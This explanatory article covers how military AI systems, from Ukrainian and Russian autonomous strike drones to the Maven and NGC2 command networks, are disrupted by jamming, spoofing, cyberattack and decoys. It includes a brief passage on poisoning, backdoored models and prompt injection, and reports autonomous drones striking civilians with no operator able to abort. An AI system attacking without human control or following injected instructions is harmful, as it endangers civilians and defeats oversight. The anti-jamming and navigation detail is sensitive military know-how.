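# Resilience of military AI systems against cyberattack, jamming and deception

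## What military AI consists of and how an enemy can disrupt it

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does part of an armed force's work of seeing, navigating, sorting or planning. The Carnegie Endowment's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* describes American systems as mostly narrow applications that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics, and finds that drones still need considerable attention from their pilots. An enemy can try to disable such systems without destroying them by hacking their software, jamming their radio signals or placing decoys in front of their cameras. Resilience is the ability of a system and its users to continue the mission while under attack and to recover afterwards.

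Planners increasingly treat interference as normal. *AI and autonomy in contested operations* (Daniels, 2026), an Atlantic Council report supported by several technology firms, advises US forces to assume that jamming, cyberattack or anti-satellite weapons will leave them with poor or no connections in most future operations. US documents abbreviate these contested conditions to DDIL (denied, degraded, intermittent and limited).

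*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), separates military AI into two levels, the individual machine and the software that directs many machines at once. Small strike drones are the most familiar example of the machine. Two American programmes, the Maven Smart System and Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), are well-documented examples of the directing software.

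### The strike drone

The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone steers by live video from its camera. A radio link carries the video to the crew and their commands back to the drone. Some drones also have a satellite navigation receiver to work out their position. In Ukraine, the usual model in 2022 had 7-inch propellers, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, but units later preferred 9- and 10-inch versions, which carry more and fly further. The AI runs on an add-on module that manufacturers can fit to many airframes. The module is a compact chip with software, and sometimes has its own camera. Because the chip is cheap and has little computing power, Ukrainian firms train small recognition models on small sets of images, which also lets them retrain quickly when conditions at the front change.

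The module usually handles terminal guidance, steering the drone over the last stretch to a target that a person has normally chosen. The software stores an image of the target and remains locked on even if the target moves or the link fails (Institute for the Study of War, 2025). The BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* puts the self-guided stretch at a few hundred metres. CSIS reports that target recognition works from further away, at about 1 km on average in combat and up to 2 km in the best conditions. Even so, the Institute for the Study of War judged in June 2025 that these drones could not tell targets apart without human help, and CSIS found that Ukrainian forces left a person to decide whether to engage.

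Such drones were rare until recently. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when it built nearly 2 million drones of all kinds. By July 2026, autonomous attack drones were a common sight hitting Russian supply lines, according to Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026).

A single FPV drone strike still takes three to six people, according to CSIS: a pilot for each drone, an operator who watches the sensor and electronic warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who makes the decisions. They all depend on the link to the drone, and when it breaks, most unmanned systems crash or drift off course.

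### The command network

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to sort drone footage by computer, because cameras were recording more than analysts could watch. Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over as the main contractor. Staff now use the Maven Smart System, which puts data from many sources on one map. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources in 2024.

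Recognition models search live satellite and drone video and draw a yellow box around each possible target, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label. The software then ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike the target, using measures such as distance, fuel and time to arrive. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, answer questions about uploaded documents and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

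CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, classes Maven as an AI decision-support system, meaning software that helps people take in information and act on it. In an exercise, 20 people using Maven matched the targeting work of about 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. During the war with Iran that began in February 2026, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports officials' figures of 13,000 targets in 38 days and a rise from about 50,000 users in January to over 100,000 in September. These figures do not measure how many targets were the right ones, and Carnegie Endowment researchers found that the faster, larger air campaign had not brought strategic success.

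Maven also depends on companies outside the armed forces. Its language-model tools ran on Anthropic's Claude until the company and the Pentagon fell out over contract limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, as saying that the Maven work had moved to other models months earlier and that relying on one model had been a mistake. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, reports that Palantir's technology chief said in October that the change had no operational impact. Both men had reason to play down the disruption.

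NGC2, the US Army's new software-based command network, reaches further down the ranks, from corps headquarters to the individual soldier. It replaces separate systems for artillery, logistics and airspace with shared data. The U.S. Army's *NGC2* describes four layers: the hardware, the transport networks that move data, the data itself and the applications soldiers use. The transport layer can draw on private 5G, satellites and ground-based radio links. In July 2026, after a desert exercise with a full division, the Army declared the network ready to spread across the force, although the division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, called it "functional but not optimized" in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026). Anduril leads work on the data layer, and its partner Palantir also supplies Maven.

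### One mission, from sensor to strike

Suppose that a headquarters is hunting a truck-mounted missile launcher and means to hit it with a small drone.

When a reconnaissance aircraft films a road, the enemy can change what the camera records without touching the software, by parking a dummy launcher in the open or hiding the real one under netting. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, points out that altering the surroundings bypasses the entry points that ordinary computer security protects.

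The video then passes into the command network, where a model labels the launcher and the software combines that label with radar and intercepted signals. An intruder in the network could delete the record, change its coordinates or block the feed. Someone might also have tampered with the model's training images months earlier. Bad data can also do harm without enemy interference. On 28 February 2026, a US missile strike hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, killing more than 170 people. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports a preliminary Central Command finding that intelligence maps still showed the building as part of a military base, and that it was added to an AI-generated target list without adequate supervision. Whether AI contributed is unclear; officials told the *New York Times* that human error was the likelier cause. A map falsified by an enemy would mislead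 a staff in the same way.

Next, an officer looks at the boxed launcher and the ranked weapons and approves a strike. The enemy may mislead this officer directly with a forged report, or may simply benefit from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, has said that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot. Klare cites Nilza Amaral of the research institute Chatham House, who worries that approval could become "a mere formality".

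The drone crew receives the order and launches. The mission now depends on the radio link, which the enemy can jam, and on satellite navigation, which the enemy can jam or falsify. Over the last few hundred metres the drone relies on its camera again, which gives the enemy a second chance to draw the strike onto the dummy launcher. After the strike, damage reports go back to the network, and Maven can turn them into a new target list within minutes. A false report that the real launcher is burning could therefore remove it from the list while it still works.

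### Four kinds of attack

Jamming drowns a radio signal in noise or interference so that the receiver cannot use it. Spoofing sends a false signal that the receiver accepts as real. Spoofing can be harder for a crew to notice. A jammed video feed visibly breaks up, but a spoofed satellite navigation receiver keeps reporting a position, but the wrong one, an effect described in an analysis quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons*. For the control links of small drones, jamming seems to be the bigger problem. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war*, an account from a team in Ukraine, found Russian forces far better at broadband jamming than at systematic spoofing, though the Ukrainian links were in theory vulnerable to both.

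In a cyberattack, an attacker enters a computer system or network without permission in order to read, change or block what is in it. Deception causes an enemy's sensors or software to produce false results, or its people to believe something false, and it can succeed even when every component works as designed. Spoofing is strictly a form of deception, but the separate term is useful because its remedies are in the receiver.

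| Attack | Possible effect on the strike drone | Possible effect on the command network |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Video and commands stop; the receiver loses its position | Units drop off the network and the shared map goes out of date |
| Spoofing | The drone flies to the wrong place | Friendly units appear where they are not |
| Cyberattack | A corrupted model arrives with a software update | Records change, disappear or leak |
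| Deception | The camera locks on to a decoy | A dummy vehicle or forged report enters the target list |

### Security, robustness and resilience

Security means keeping attackers out, and robustness means coping with unfamiliar inputs. The National Academies define robustness as meeting mission requirements when the operating environment varies, and would test it by changing the weather, the background or the objects in view. A drone can have one quality without the other. For example, its link may be strongly encrypted while its recognition model fails in snow, or the model may cope well with snow but run on a chip that an intruder has altered.

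Resilience describes how well people, as well as equipment, cope once protection has failed. If jamming brings down the drone but the crew passes the launcher's position to an artillery battery by field telephone, the unit was resilient even though the drone was not robust. The National Academies use the word more narrowly, to mean countering the effects of an attack after someone has detected it. That definition excludes undetected attacks, which a unit may still survive if it never relied on a single source.

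### Why learned models add weaknesses

Programmers write the rules of ordinary software, so after an accident investigators can usually find the rule that failed. Engineers instead train a recognition model on labelled images, using a procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels, so the code contains no description of what a launcher looks like. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) concludes from this that nobody can reliably predict how such a system will behave outside its training conditions.

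The National Academies give the example of a model that is inaccurate in freezing weather because its training images include none. The model also cannot reliably signal that an image is unlike anything in its training, and may label it anyway. Performance can also decline gradually as dirt builds up on a lens or a landscape changes, and an update to the sensor's software can reduce it too.

Attackers can compromise an AI model through its training, a route that ordinary software lacks. In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the examples a model learns from so that it later behaves wrongly. If the attacker plants a backdoor, the model performs normally until a chosen trigger appears in view, and testers cannot try every possible trigger. The quick retraining that keeps Ukrainian drone models current creates a further risk of poisoning, because the enemy controls part of what battlefield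 cameras film.

Other weaknesses appear once a model is in use. An attacker may alter an input so that the model misreads it (an adversarial example), or query the model repeatedly to learn about its training data. Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads so that the model follows them. This is a concern for any tool that processes uploaded documents.

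It is debatable how much these attacks matter compared with ordinary hacking. The National Academies judged in 2023 that conventional threats, such as software flaws, insiders and compromised suppliers, often dominate. They also found that much of the research on attacking models assumes free access to the model, which a well-protected Air Force system would not give. That reasoning applies better to a guarded headquarters than to a cheap drone. Ukrainian developers often build on open-source vision models, which an enemy can also download, and an attack developed on one model sometimes works against another. The judgement also predates Maven's use of language models.

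### Five views of the remedy

Supporters of onboard autonomy want machines that can navigate, track or act using only their own sensors and computers when the communications link is lost. Specialists in electronic protection would rather keep radios and navigation receivers working through jamming and spoofing. Advocates of secure software focus on guarding code, data and models, and on containing any intruder who gets through. Those who favour backup command arrangements rely on spare channels and on subordinates who know the aim well enough to act when out of contact. People who stress training hold that a force's success depends on whether its soldiers can tell when the AI is wrong and carry on without it. Most experts want some of all five and differ mainly over which to rely on when money, weight and training time are limited.

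## The case for drones that can finish a mission without a radio link

If a drone needs neither its pilot's commands nor a video link, a jammer has nothing to interrupt. Many Ukrainian developers, and some analysts who write for Western armed forces, conclude that the best answer to jamming is to have the drone do the pilot's work. In *Chasing True AI Autonomy*, Goncharuk (2025) urges the United States and its allies to build machines that perceive, decide and act by themselves, and warns that their current systems collapse "the moment the battlefield cuts the cord". In a profile of the Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law by Ukraine's Arms Monitor, the firm's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, compares the fully autonomous drone of the future to a grenade, because any soldier with basic skills could use it, even under heavy jamming.

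dev.ua's *Artificial intelligence in FPV drones will make traditional electronic warfare useless* reports a Ukrainian military view that short-range jammers will lose their relevance, so defenders should concentrate on detecting a drone's launch early.

Chivers (2025), in the *New York Times*, describes the kind of strike these developers have in mind. A Russian drone team had moved into warehouses at Borysivka, a village on the Russian border. Jammers stopped two ordinary quadcopters that a Ukrainian pilot sent against the team. Another crew then flew a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The pilot locked it onto a building and gave up control. The signal failed during the descent, but the drone carried on and exploded against an outside wall. It was unclear whether the explosion hurt anyone inside.

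The case for these drones depends on how much of a mission they can do alone. Existing software steers a drone well into a target that a person has marked. It can often navigate without satellites, though not in all weather or at every altitude. Choosing the right target without human help is much harder.

### Terminal guidance, step by step

The pilot flies the drone to the target area by hand. When a vehicle or bunker comes into view, an enlarged picture in the corner of the screen helps the pilot identify it. The pilot places a cursor over the target and flips a switch, and the software takes over.

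In the version that The Fourth Law showed to CSIS, one program follows the target and another flies the drone. A tracker of this general type starts with the small patch of image under the cursor. The target barely moves in the fraction of a second between frames, so the software searches each new frame near the old position for the closest match and moves its box there. It also has to update the stored patch, because a lorry looks larger and shows different sides as the drone approaches. A neural network in The Fourth Law's module redraws the target's outline throughout, which should help keep the box from sliding onto the background. The flight program turns the drone to follow the box and corrects for wind.

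The pilot can still nudge the drone towards a weak point, such as thin armour, while the link lasts. If the link drops, the drone continues because its camera, tracker and flight controls are on board.

Chivers watched the Ukrainian firm NORDA Dynamics test its module against a car in open farmland. The test pilot marked the car and let go of the controls, and the drone dived close to it before the pilot steered away. For half an hour, the driver's turns failed to throw off the drone. But the conditions were easy, with a single slow car, daylight, and no trees or power lines in the way.

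Handing control to the drone's software before the final approach helps with several problems. Many Russian jammers protect only the 200–300 metres around a valuable target, according to CSIS, so a pilot who locks on from further away no longer needs the link when the drone enters the jammed area. NORDA's early modules could guide a drone over its last 400 metres, and by summer 2025 the company had extended this to 2,000 metres. Hills and buildings can also block the signal as a drone descends. Video and commands can lag by two to three seconds, and a lorry at 60 km/h travels 33 to 50 metres in that time, so a pilot steering by the delayed video aims behind it.

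Terminal guidance covers only a short part of the flight, so it does little about jamming earlier on. Chivers reports that more than 20 minutes often pass between launch and final approach. The last 2,000 metres take a minute and a half at 80 km/h, a typical top speed for an FPV drone. Some modules also have a cruise mode, which holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area and the pilot regains control. Cruise mode cannot look for a target, and it is useful only if the signal returns.

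Losing the link also removes the operator's control, a problem that tends to go unnoticed when strikes succeed. Ukrainian crews keep a person in control by letting the operator override the software, but an override needs a signal. If the tracker switches from a military lorry to a civilian one after the link has dropped, nobody can call off the attack.

### Navigation without satellites

A drone that is out of contact with its pilot needs a way to determine its position. If jamming or spoofing rules out satellite navigation, the obvious substitute is a set of inertial sensors, which measure the drone's motion without sending or receiving signals. Accelerometers measure changes in speed, and gyroscopes measure rotation. Starting from a known point, the computer adds up the accelerations to get the speed, then adds up the speeds to get the position.

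The trouble is that small errors add up too. Suppose an accelerometer has a constant bias, meaning that it always reads slightly too high. After a time *t*, the computed speed is wrong by the bias multiplied by *t*. The position is wrong by the accumulated speed error:

error = ½ × bias × time²

An accelerometer bias of 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of the pull of gravity, causes a position error of 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 km after ten. The error grows with the square of the flying time.

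Better sensors help only to a limited extent, for the same reason. Cutting the bias to a tenth cuts the error at any given moment to a tenth, but the drone can fly only about three times as long before the error reaches the same size. Gyroscope errors add to the problem because they distort the computer's estimate of which way is down. If that estimate is wrong by just 0.06 degrees, the computer counts a small part of gravity as forward acceleration, which produces the same bias as in the example.

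Cameras can limit the drift in two ways. In visual odometry, software picks out features on the ground, such as the corner of a roof, and works out the drone's movement from how they shift between frames. This slows the drift but does not end it, since each estimate builds on the one before. Map matching compares the camera's view with satellite images or terrain data stored on board before take-off. A match gives the drone's actual position, however long it has been flying, and allows the computer to correct the sensors. If a match after one minute shows that the inertial estimate is 18 metres out, the computer can calculate an accelerometer bias of 0.01 m/s² and subtract it from then on.

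Ukraine's long-range drones depend on this method to cross a belt of Russian jammers about 60 km deep along the border. An industry representative told CSIS that some of them compare what their sensors record with stored satellite and terrain data, and follow routes of more than 1,000 waypoints to avoid air defences. The American company Vermeer sells a module of about half a kilogram that makes this comparison using two cameras and a small computer. Its founder and an employee in Ukraine told Chivers that it had guided drones to verified hits inside Russia. Jamming and spoofing cannot affect the module directly, because it uses no radio signal.

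But both camera methods need a view of recognisable ground. Fog, snow and darkness can hide it, and open water has no landmarks. Height matters too. The drone maker Skydio could at first use visual odometry only below 30 metres, because the view from higher up had too few distinct features, but it later raised the limit to 300 metres. Map matching works best from high up, where the view resembles a satellite photograph. The Carnegie Endowment notes that low-flying FPV drones have no equivalent images to compare against, and that the best systems combine several kinds of sensor, which small, cheap drones struggle to carry. Vermeer is also developing a version that navigates by the sky, for flights over cloud or water.

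Some drones need a radio link even when they can work out their own position. In 2024 the American firm Shield AI tested its V-BAT reconnaissance drone against seven jammers at a Ukrainian range. Ukrainian forces then flew it 95 km into contested territory, where it found a battery of Buk air-defence missiles. CSIS reports that the V-BAT sent back the coordinates and that Ukrainian forces hit the battery with rockets. The company says that software that could estimate the aircraft's position without satellites was crucial. But a reconnaissance drone is much less useful if it cannot report what it finds until it lands, so the case for doing without links applies mainly to attack drones.

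### How much autonomy improves the hit rate

CSIS found in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. Crews could often hit a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine.

The saving in drones is largely the higher success rate expressed another way. If each drone succeeds with probability *p*, a crew needs an average of 1/*p* drones per hit, which is just over eight at a 12% success rate and 1.3 at 75%. CSIS also describes the improvement as three to four times, which fits a starting rate of 20%. From a starting rate of 10%, it would be seven or eight times.

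How much a unit gains from the software depends heavily on its pilots' skill. Highly skilled pilots told CSIS that they succeed 30–50% of the time without it. A rise to 70–80% would multiply their success rate by between 1.4 and 2.7, so the software seems to help novices most. Success is also defined fairly loosely. Ukrainian forces expect the drone to strike within a "reasonable radius", which may disable a tank without destroying it.

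These figures come from interviews with Ukrainian officers and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Several people from different organisations agreed on them, so they are unlikely to be pure invention, but some of those interviewed sell the equipment. Interviews also cannot show how much of the result is due to the software rather than to better airframes or crews. For example, according to Chivers, Schmidt's team appears to have supplied the Bumblebee to some of Ukraine's best-run units, and those units save it for important missions.

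Manufacturers have since given figures in the same range. In June 2025 Azhnyuk put the gain from The Fourth Law's module at two to three times, according to dev.ua's *The founder of miltech startup TheFourthLaw said the company's autonomy module increases*. The company later claimed two to four times, and Ukraine's Arms Monitor gives its drones a hit rate of around 80% in combat. A sales pamphlet for the Bumblebee advertises direct hits in over 70% of autonomous attacks. These figures only weakly confirm the CSIS estimate. The Fourth Law was among the firms CSIS interviewed, so its figures are not independent of that estimate. The pamphlet also attributes the Bumblebee's resistance to jamming partly to backup communications and frequency-hopping radios, so the drone's record is not evidence for autonomy alone. In August 2026 the Carnegie Endowment repeated the CSIS numbers and added that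 the strikes' precision remained low.

Technicians in Ukraine's 13th Khartia Brigade, which flies the Bumblebee, told Chivers that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. This may be consistent with the higher hit rates, because a good pilot with a clear signal can pick out the weakest part of a vehicle, while the software does better when the signal fails. The same brigade reported that three Bumblebees and an ordinary FPV drone destroyed a howitzer under a log roof. In April 2025 two Bumblebees stopped an armoured vehicle that carried a jammer and heavy anti-drone protection, although it kept moving after the first hit.

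The technology's spread through 2026 suggests that units find it worth having. NORDA alone had supplied more than 50,000 modules by the end of 2025. In *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*, Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn list greater autonomy among the reasons for Ukraine's recovery in 2026. They give at least as much weight to mass production, longer range and strikes on Russian jammers and radars, so the gains on the ground do not show how often autonomous drones hit their targets. A firmer estimate would require records of comparable missions flown by the same crews with the software on and off.

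### Ukrainian and Russian programmes

Ukraine's interest in autonomy comes partly from a shortage of soldiers. Officers told CSIS that their main technological aim is to remove people from direct combat, and most companies are working towards this by automating one function at a time. One of them, The Fourth Law, began with terminal guidance and in 2025 launched a module that times the release of a bomb, after which the pilot regains control and flies the drone home. It plans to add automatic target search, navigation without satellites, and automatic take-off and landing.

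Other Ukrainian systems automate different parts of the flight. The Lyutyi, a long-range drone reportedly responsible for up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, flies parts of its route by itself, but a person steers most of the final approach. Ukrainian officials would not tell CSIS how the operator stays in contact. The company X-Drone automates both stages with software that helps a drone reach a distant area and then recognises a particular kind of target, such as a fuel tank. Its founder told Chivers that a drone could otherwise fly 500 km and fail by narrowly missing its target.

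Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister, wants to go further, and in June 2026 described the next step as cheap drones that search for targets and destroy them, according to dev.ua's *Fedorov*. Part of this already exists. A soldier quoted by Kuzakov and Martyshchenko of Radio Svoboda in October said that the software sometimes marks a target before the pilot has seen it. Swarms, in which many drones coordinate among themselves, are further off, and The Fourth Law considers the term overused. Swarms that coordinate by radio would also again need links that survive jamming.

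Russia seems to have moved sooner to remove the operator altogether. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. Ukrainian engineers who examined intercepted V2Us found a computer powerful enough to run recognition software, but no communication equipment through which an operator could control them. The drones also flew through jammed areas, attacked targets without instructions and appeared to coordinate in groups by recognising markings on one another, which requires no radio. Russia continued to deploy them despite civilian casualties.

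The Molniya, a cheaper drone, began as a garage project by civilian engineers and volunteers before the state paid for mass production. On 6 July 2026, one struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) reports that an analysis of the wreckage found the drone's AI system had selected the target. The drone carried an unencrypted Jetson Orin computer made by the American company Nvidia, according to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026). Debris from a Lancet, a more established Russian attack drone, has also fallen in central Kyiv. In TSN's *How AI-guided Lancet drone reached central Kyiv*, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman said that Lancets with visual recognition need no control signal.

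Russia has built drones that can finish a mission without a radio link, even though it doesn't lead in AI research. Bondar found that Russian developers adapt open-weight models from Western and Chinese companies, and that American firms supplied more than half of 705 AI-related components recovered from Russian drones.

Not everyone accepts that such drones are fully autonomous. The Carnegie Endowment maintained in August 2026 that all unmanned systems still need at least one human pilot, which is hard to reconcile with a drone that has no radio. The disagreement may be partly about definitions, since people still choose where to send a V2U and what its software should look for. But the missing radio is good evidence that nobody controls the drone in flight, though much weaker evidence that it attacks the right targets, and civilian deaths suggest that it often may not.

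### How much computing a drone can carry

A cheap chip can follow a marked target because the task takes little computing. Telling a working tank from a wreck, or a soldier from a farmer, takes far more. General-purpose AI, such as large language models, might eventually make these judgements. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, examined whether it could make them on a drone under jamming.

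GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* finds that current small, specialised models respond quickly but cannot handle many of the complex decisions that arise in battle. Current large models can reason about context but are too slow for many drone tasks and have not proved reliable when conditions vary. More capable models also need heavier, more expensive chips that draw more power.

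If an armed force runs the large model on a computer elsewhere and sends its decisions to the drone, the drone again depends on the radio link that autonomy was meant to remove. *Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* (2026) notes that large models already often force drones to rely on ground computers, which adds delay. GovAI therefore expects armed forces to mix approaches. The most sophisticated autonomy would appear first on drones that use outside computers and on a few large, expensive aircraft, while small, mass-produced drones would have simpler autonomy.

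The Carnegie Endowment reports that the best object-detection models for small computers perform about 30% worse than laboratory versions. *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026) timed generative models on a small board of the kind a drone could carry. The fastest took about four seconds for each decision, and another took about seventeen. A drone at 80 km/h covers roughly 90 metres in four seconds and 380 metres in seventeen, which could be most of its final approach. A few seconds may be acceptable for the occasional mission decisions the paper considers, such as whether to turn back in strong wind. During the tests, the board was not running navigation or recognition software, which it would also have to run on a real flight.

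The weight and power consumption of onboard computing hardware also reduce flying time. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026) reports that the motors of research drones weighing about 30 grams use more than 95% of the available power, and that adding a 5-gram visual navigation unit to one of these drones shortened its flight from about 440 seconds to 340. The same unit would shorten the flight of an attack drone that lifts several kilograms by a much smaller share, but a chip for a large AI model weighs more and uses far more power.

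GovAI estimates that models as capable as today's best won't fit on most drones for at least one to three years, assuming current hardware limits and trends in model efficiency continue. The estimate covers only whether a model fits, and one that fits might still run too slowly or perform the task poorly. In the meantime, GovAI expects armed forces to use less reliable autonomy where mistakes would do less harm, such as on unarmed drones or in places without civilians or friendly troops.

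These limits do not weaken the case for terminal guidance, which already works on cheap hardware, but they are reasons to doubt that a drone could soon run a whole mission as well as a human crew. An enemy can also use decoys and camouflage against the drone's model. Some units avoid the remaining need for a radio link by steering drones through fibre-optic cable.

GovAI advises the US armed forces to keep training large numbers of drone pilots for the foreseeable future, because AI models remain brittle in unpredictable conditions. The Fourth Law, which has a commercial interest in automation, told Ukraine's Arms Monitor that AI would not replace operators in the next two to three years, though it might perform some standard missions alone within five to ten. Russia expects to need a million drone specialists by 2030, according to Bondar.

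Automation may tempt commanders to shorten training. CSIS found that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day, whereas flying an FPV drone by hand takes many hours of practice. A crew trained only on those functions would struggle whenever fog hid the target or the tracker lost it.

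## The case for protecting radio links and satellite navigation

Specialists in electronic protection want forces to invest first in radio links that keep working under attack. When fog hides a target or a tracker switches to the wrong vehicle, a crew can take over only if its link to the drone still works.

The most obvious reason to protect radio links is that human control depends on them. Command networks such as Maven and NGC2 also need links, because their maps go out of date as soon as drones, radars and units stop reporting. *AI-Driven Tactical Communications and Networking for Defense* (Monzon Baeza, Parada and colleagues, 2025) describes armed forces as increasingly reliant on tactical networks and relay drones, and cites a Pentagon effort to join the sensors of every service in one network. Larger AI models increase the need for links, since a drone that cannot carry such a model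 has to reach it through one.

### The jamming-to-signal ratio

Engineers compare a jammer with the link it attacks by means of the jamming-to-signal ratio. This is the power that reaches the receiver from the jammer, divided by the power that reaches it from the friendly transmitter. In free space, with nothing in the way, received power falls with the square of the distance. If both transmitters use the same frequency and equal antennas, then:

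ratio = (jammer power ÷ transmitter power) × (transmitter distance ÷ jammer distance)²

Suppose a pilot controls a drone 10 km away with a 1 W transmitter, and a 10 W jammer stands 5 km from the drone. The jammer has ten times the power, and being half as far away multiplies its advantage by four, so the drone receives 40 times as much power from the jammer as from the pilot. Engineers usually give such ratios in decibels (dB), a scale on which 10 dB means a factor of 10 and 20 dB a factor of 100. A ratio of 40 is about 16 dB.

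Instead of using a 40 W transmitter, the pilot can spread the signal over a much wider band of frequencies. This can give the receiver a gain of 20 dB, which cuts the effect of the jamming to a hundredth. The signal is then 4 dB above the jamming, or 2.5 times as strong. That may be enough for a radio with good error correction, but a simpler one might still lose commands.

The margin shrinks as the drone flies away from the pilot. If the jammer lies straight ahead, 15 km from the pilot, the jamming is as strong as an unprotected signal once the drone is 3.6 km out. With the 20 dB gain, the drone reaches 11.4 km before this happens. Another 20 dB would extend that to about 14.5 km, some 460 metres short of the jammer. A good radio can therefore keep the link for most of the flight, but the link is very hard to protect in the last few hundred metres before a jammer, where terminal guidance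 already works.

Real terrain usually makes jamming harder for the pilot to overcome. GIS Reports describes Russian jammers that work from high ground well behind the front, where they often have a clear line of sight to the drone. Hills and trees may block the pilot's signal.

### Radios that are harder to jam

In direct-sequence spread spectrum, the transmitter multiplies each bit of data by a fast code that looks like random noise, which spreads the signal over a wide band. The receiver multiplies everything it picks up by the same code. This returns the transmitted signal to a narrow band and spreads out the jamming, so a filter can remove most of the jamming. The signal's gain relative to the jamming is roughly the bandwidth divided by the data rate. A link that sends 10,000 bits a second over 1 MHz has a gain of 100, or 20 dB, but it occupies about a hundred times as much spectrum as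 the data need.

Frequency hopping achieves a similar result with narrow channels. The radio changes channel many times a second, in an order that both ends calculate from a shared secret. With 100 channels, an enemy who doesn't know the order can jam them all, but only a hundredth of the jammer's power falls on the one in use. If the enemy instead concentrates the power on ten channels, it spoils about a tenth of the transmissions, which error correction can often repair. The enemy may also try to detect and follow each hop with a fast jammer, so the radio has to change channel again before the jammer can retune.

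A directional antenna on the ground concentrates radio power toward the drone, so the pilot's commands arrive stronger. It does less for the returning video if the jammer is beyond the drone, because the antenna then points at both. A directional antenna on the drone could reject jamming from ahead, but it adds weight and has to keep facing the pilot through every turn.

Some radios are designed to avoid jamming by being hard to detect. They transmit at low power, in short bursts or narrow beams, or spread the signal over such a wide band that it falls below the background noise. Cutting the power to a tenth reduces the distance at which a given receiver can detect the signal to about a third. But it also raises the jamming-to-signal ratio by 10 dB, so a crew has to weigh the risk of being jammed against the risk of being found and shelled.

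Relays shorten the distance the signal has to travel. In a mesh network, every radio can forward messages for the others, and the network finds another path when one radio fails. However, relaying reduces capacity. If all the radios share a channel, a message that makes three hops occupies it three times, leaving about a third of the capacity.

Applied to the same case, with the drone 10 km from the pilot and 5 km from the jammer, the measures compare as follows:

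| Measure | Jamming relative to signal | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 dB above | None |
| Ten times the transmitter power | 6 dB above | Easier for the enemy to locate |
| Ground antenna with 10 dB more gain | 6 dB above | Bulk, and the need to track the drone |
| 1 W relay 2 km from the drone | 2 dB above | A second aircraft, which the enemy can shoot down |
| Spreading with a 20 dB gain | 4 dB below | A hundred times the bandwidth |
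| Spreading and relay together | 18 dB below | Both of the above |

AI may help choose among these measures. Monzon Baeza and colleagues survey software that adapts a radio's signal processing to interference and reorganises a network when parts of it fail. They also found that many earlier studies of military AI were theoretical or limited to controlled settings. In Ukraine, people still do much of this work. An analyst in the National Guard's Typhoon drone unit told Gosselin-Malo (2025), in *Of fiber-optics and FPVs*, that he collects reports on the frequencies Russian jammers cover, looks for gaps and tells pilots which channels still work. When a pilot loses control ten minutes into a flight, the unit compares the frequencies, height and route with those of earlier losses. The gaps are getting harder to find because many Russian systems now cover almost all the frequencies in use.

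### Control and video links in Ukraine

Jammers have stopped many drones in the war in Ukraine. In 2023, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence institute, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. That figure includes losses from all causes, so it is only an upper limit on losses to jamming. Watling and Reynolds also found at least one major Russian electronic warfare system for every 10 km of front.

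Control links have since improved. A team from GIS Reports that visited a Ukrainian drone workshop in January 2026 found the links remarkably resistant to Russian jamming. Ukrainian engineers had adapted two pieces of free civilian software, one for the radio and one for the flight controller. The adapted versions show the pilot when jamming begins, switch channels automatically and can use several receivers at once. The parts and software are cheap, whereas Russian forces need a large logistical effort to flood wide bands with noise from high-powered jammers. These jammers are also easy to locate, and Ukrainian forces have deliberately targeted them.

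The account is based on a friendly visit to one elite unit and gives no loss rates. It does not show that an average crew has the same protection, but its specific details about what still fails make it more credible.

A drone's video feed is harder to protect from jamming than its commands, which take up so little data that engineers can spread them across a wide band of frequencies. A digital video feed may need 5 million bits a second, and a 20 dB spreading gain would then take about 500 MHz of spectrum, far more than a small drone's radio could normally use. Most front-line FPV drones send analogue video, which is easy to detect and jam because it has a wide bandwidth and fairly high power. One engineer told GIS Reports that Russia was trying only to blind the pilots, not to take over the drones.

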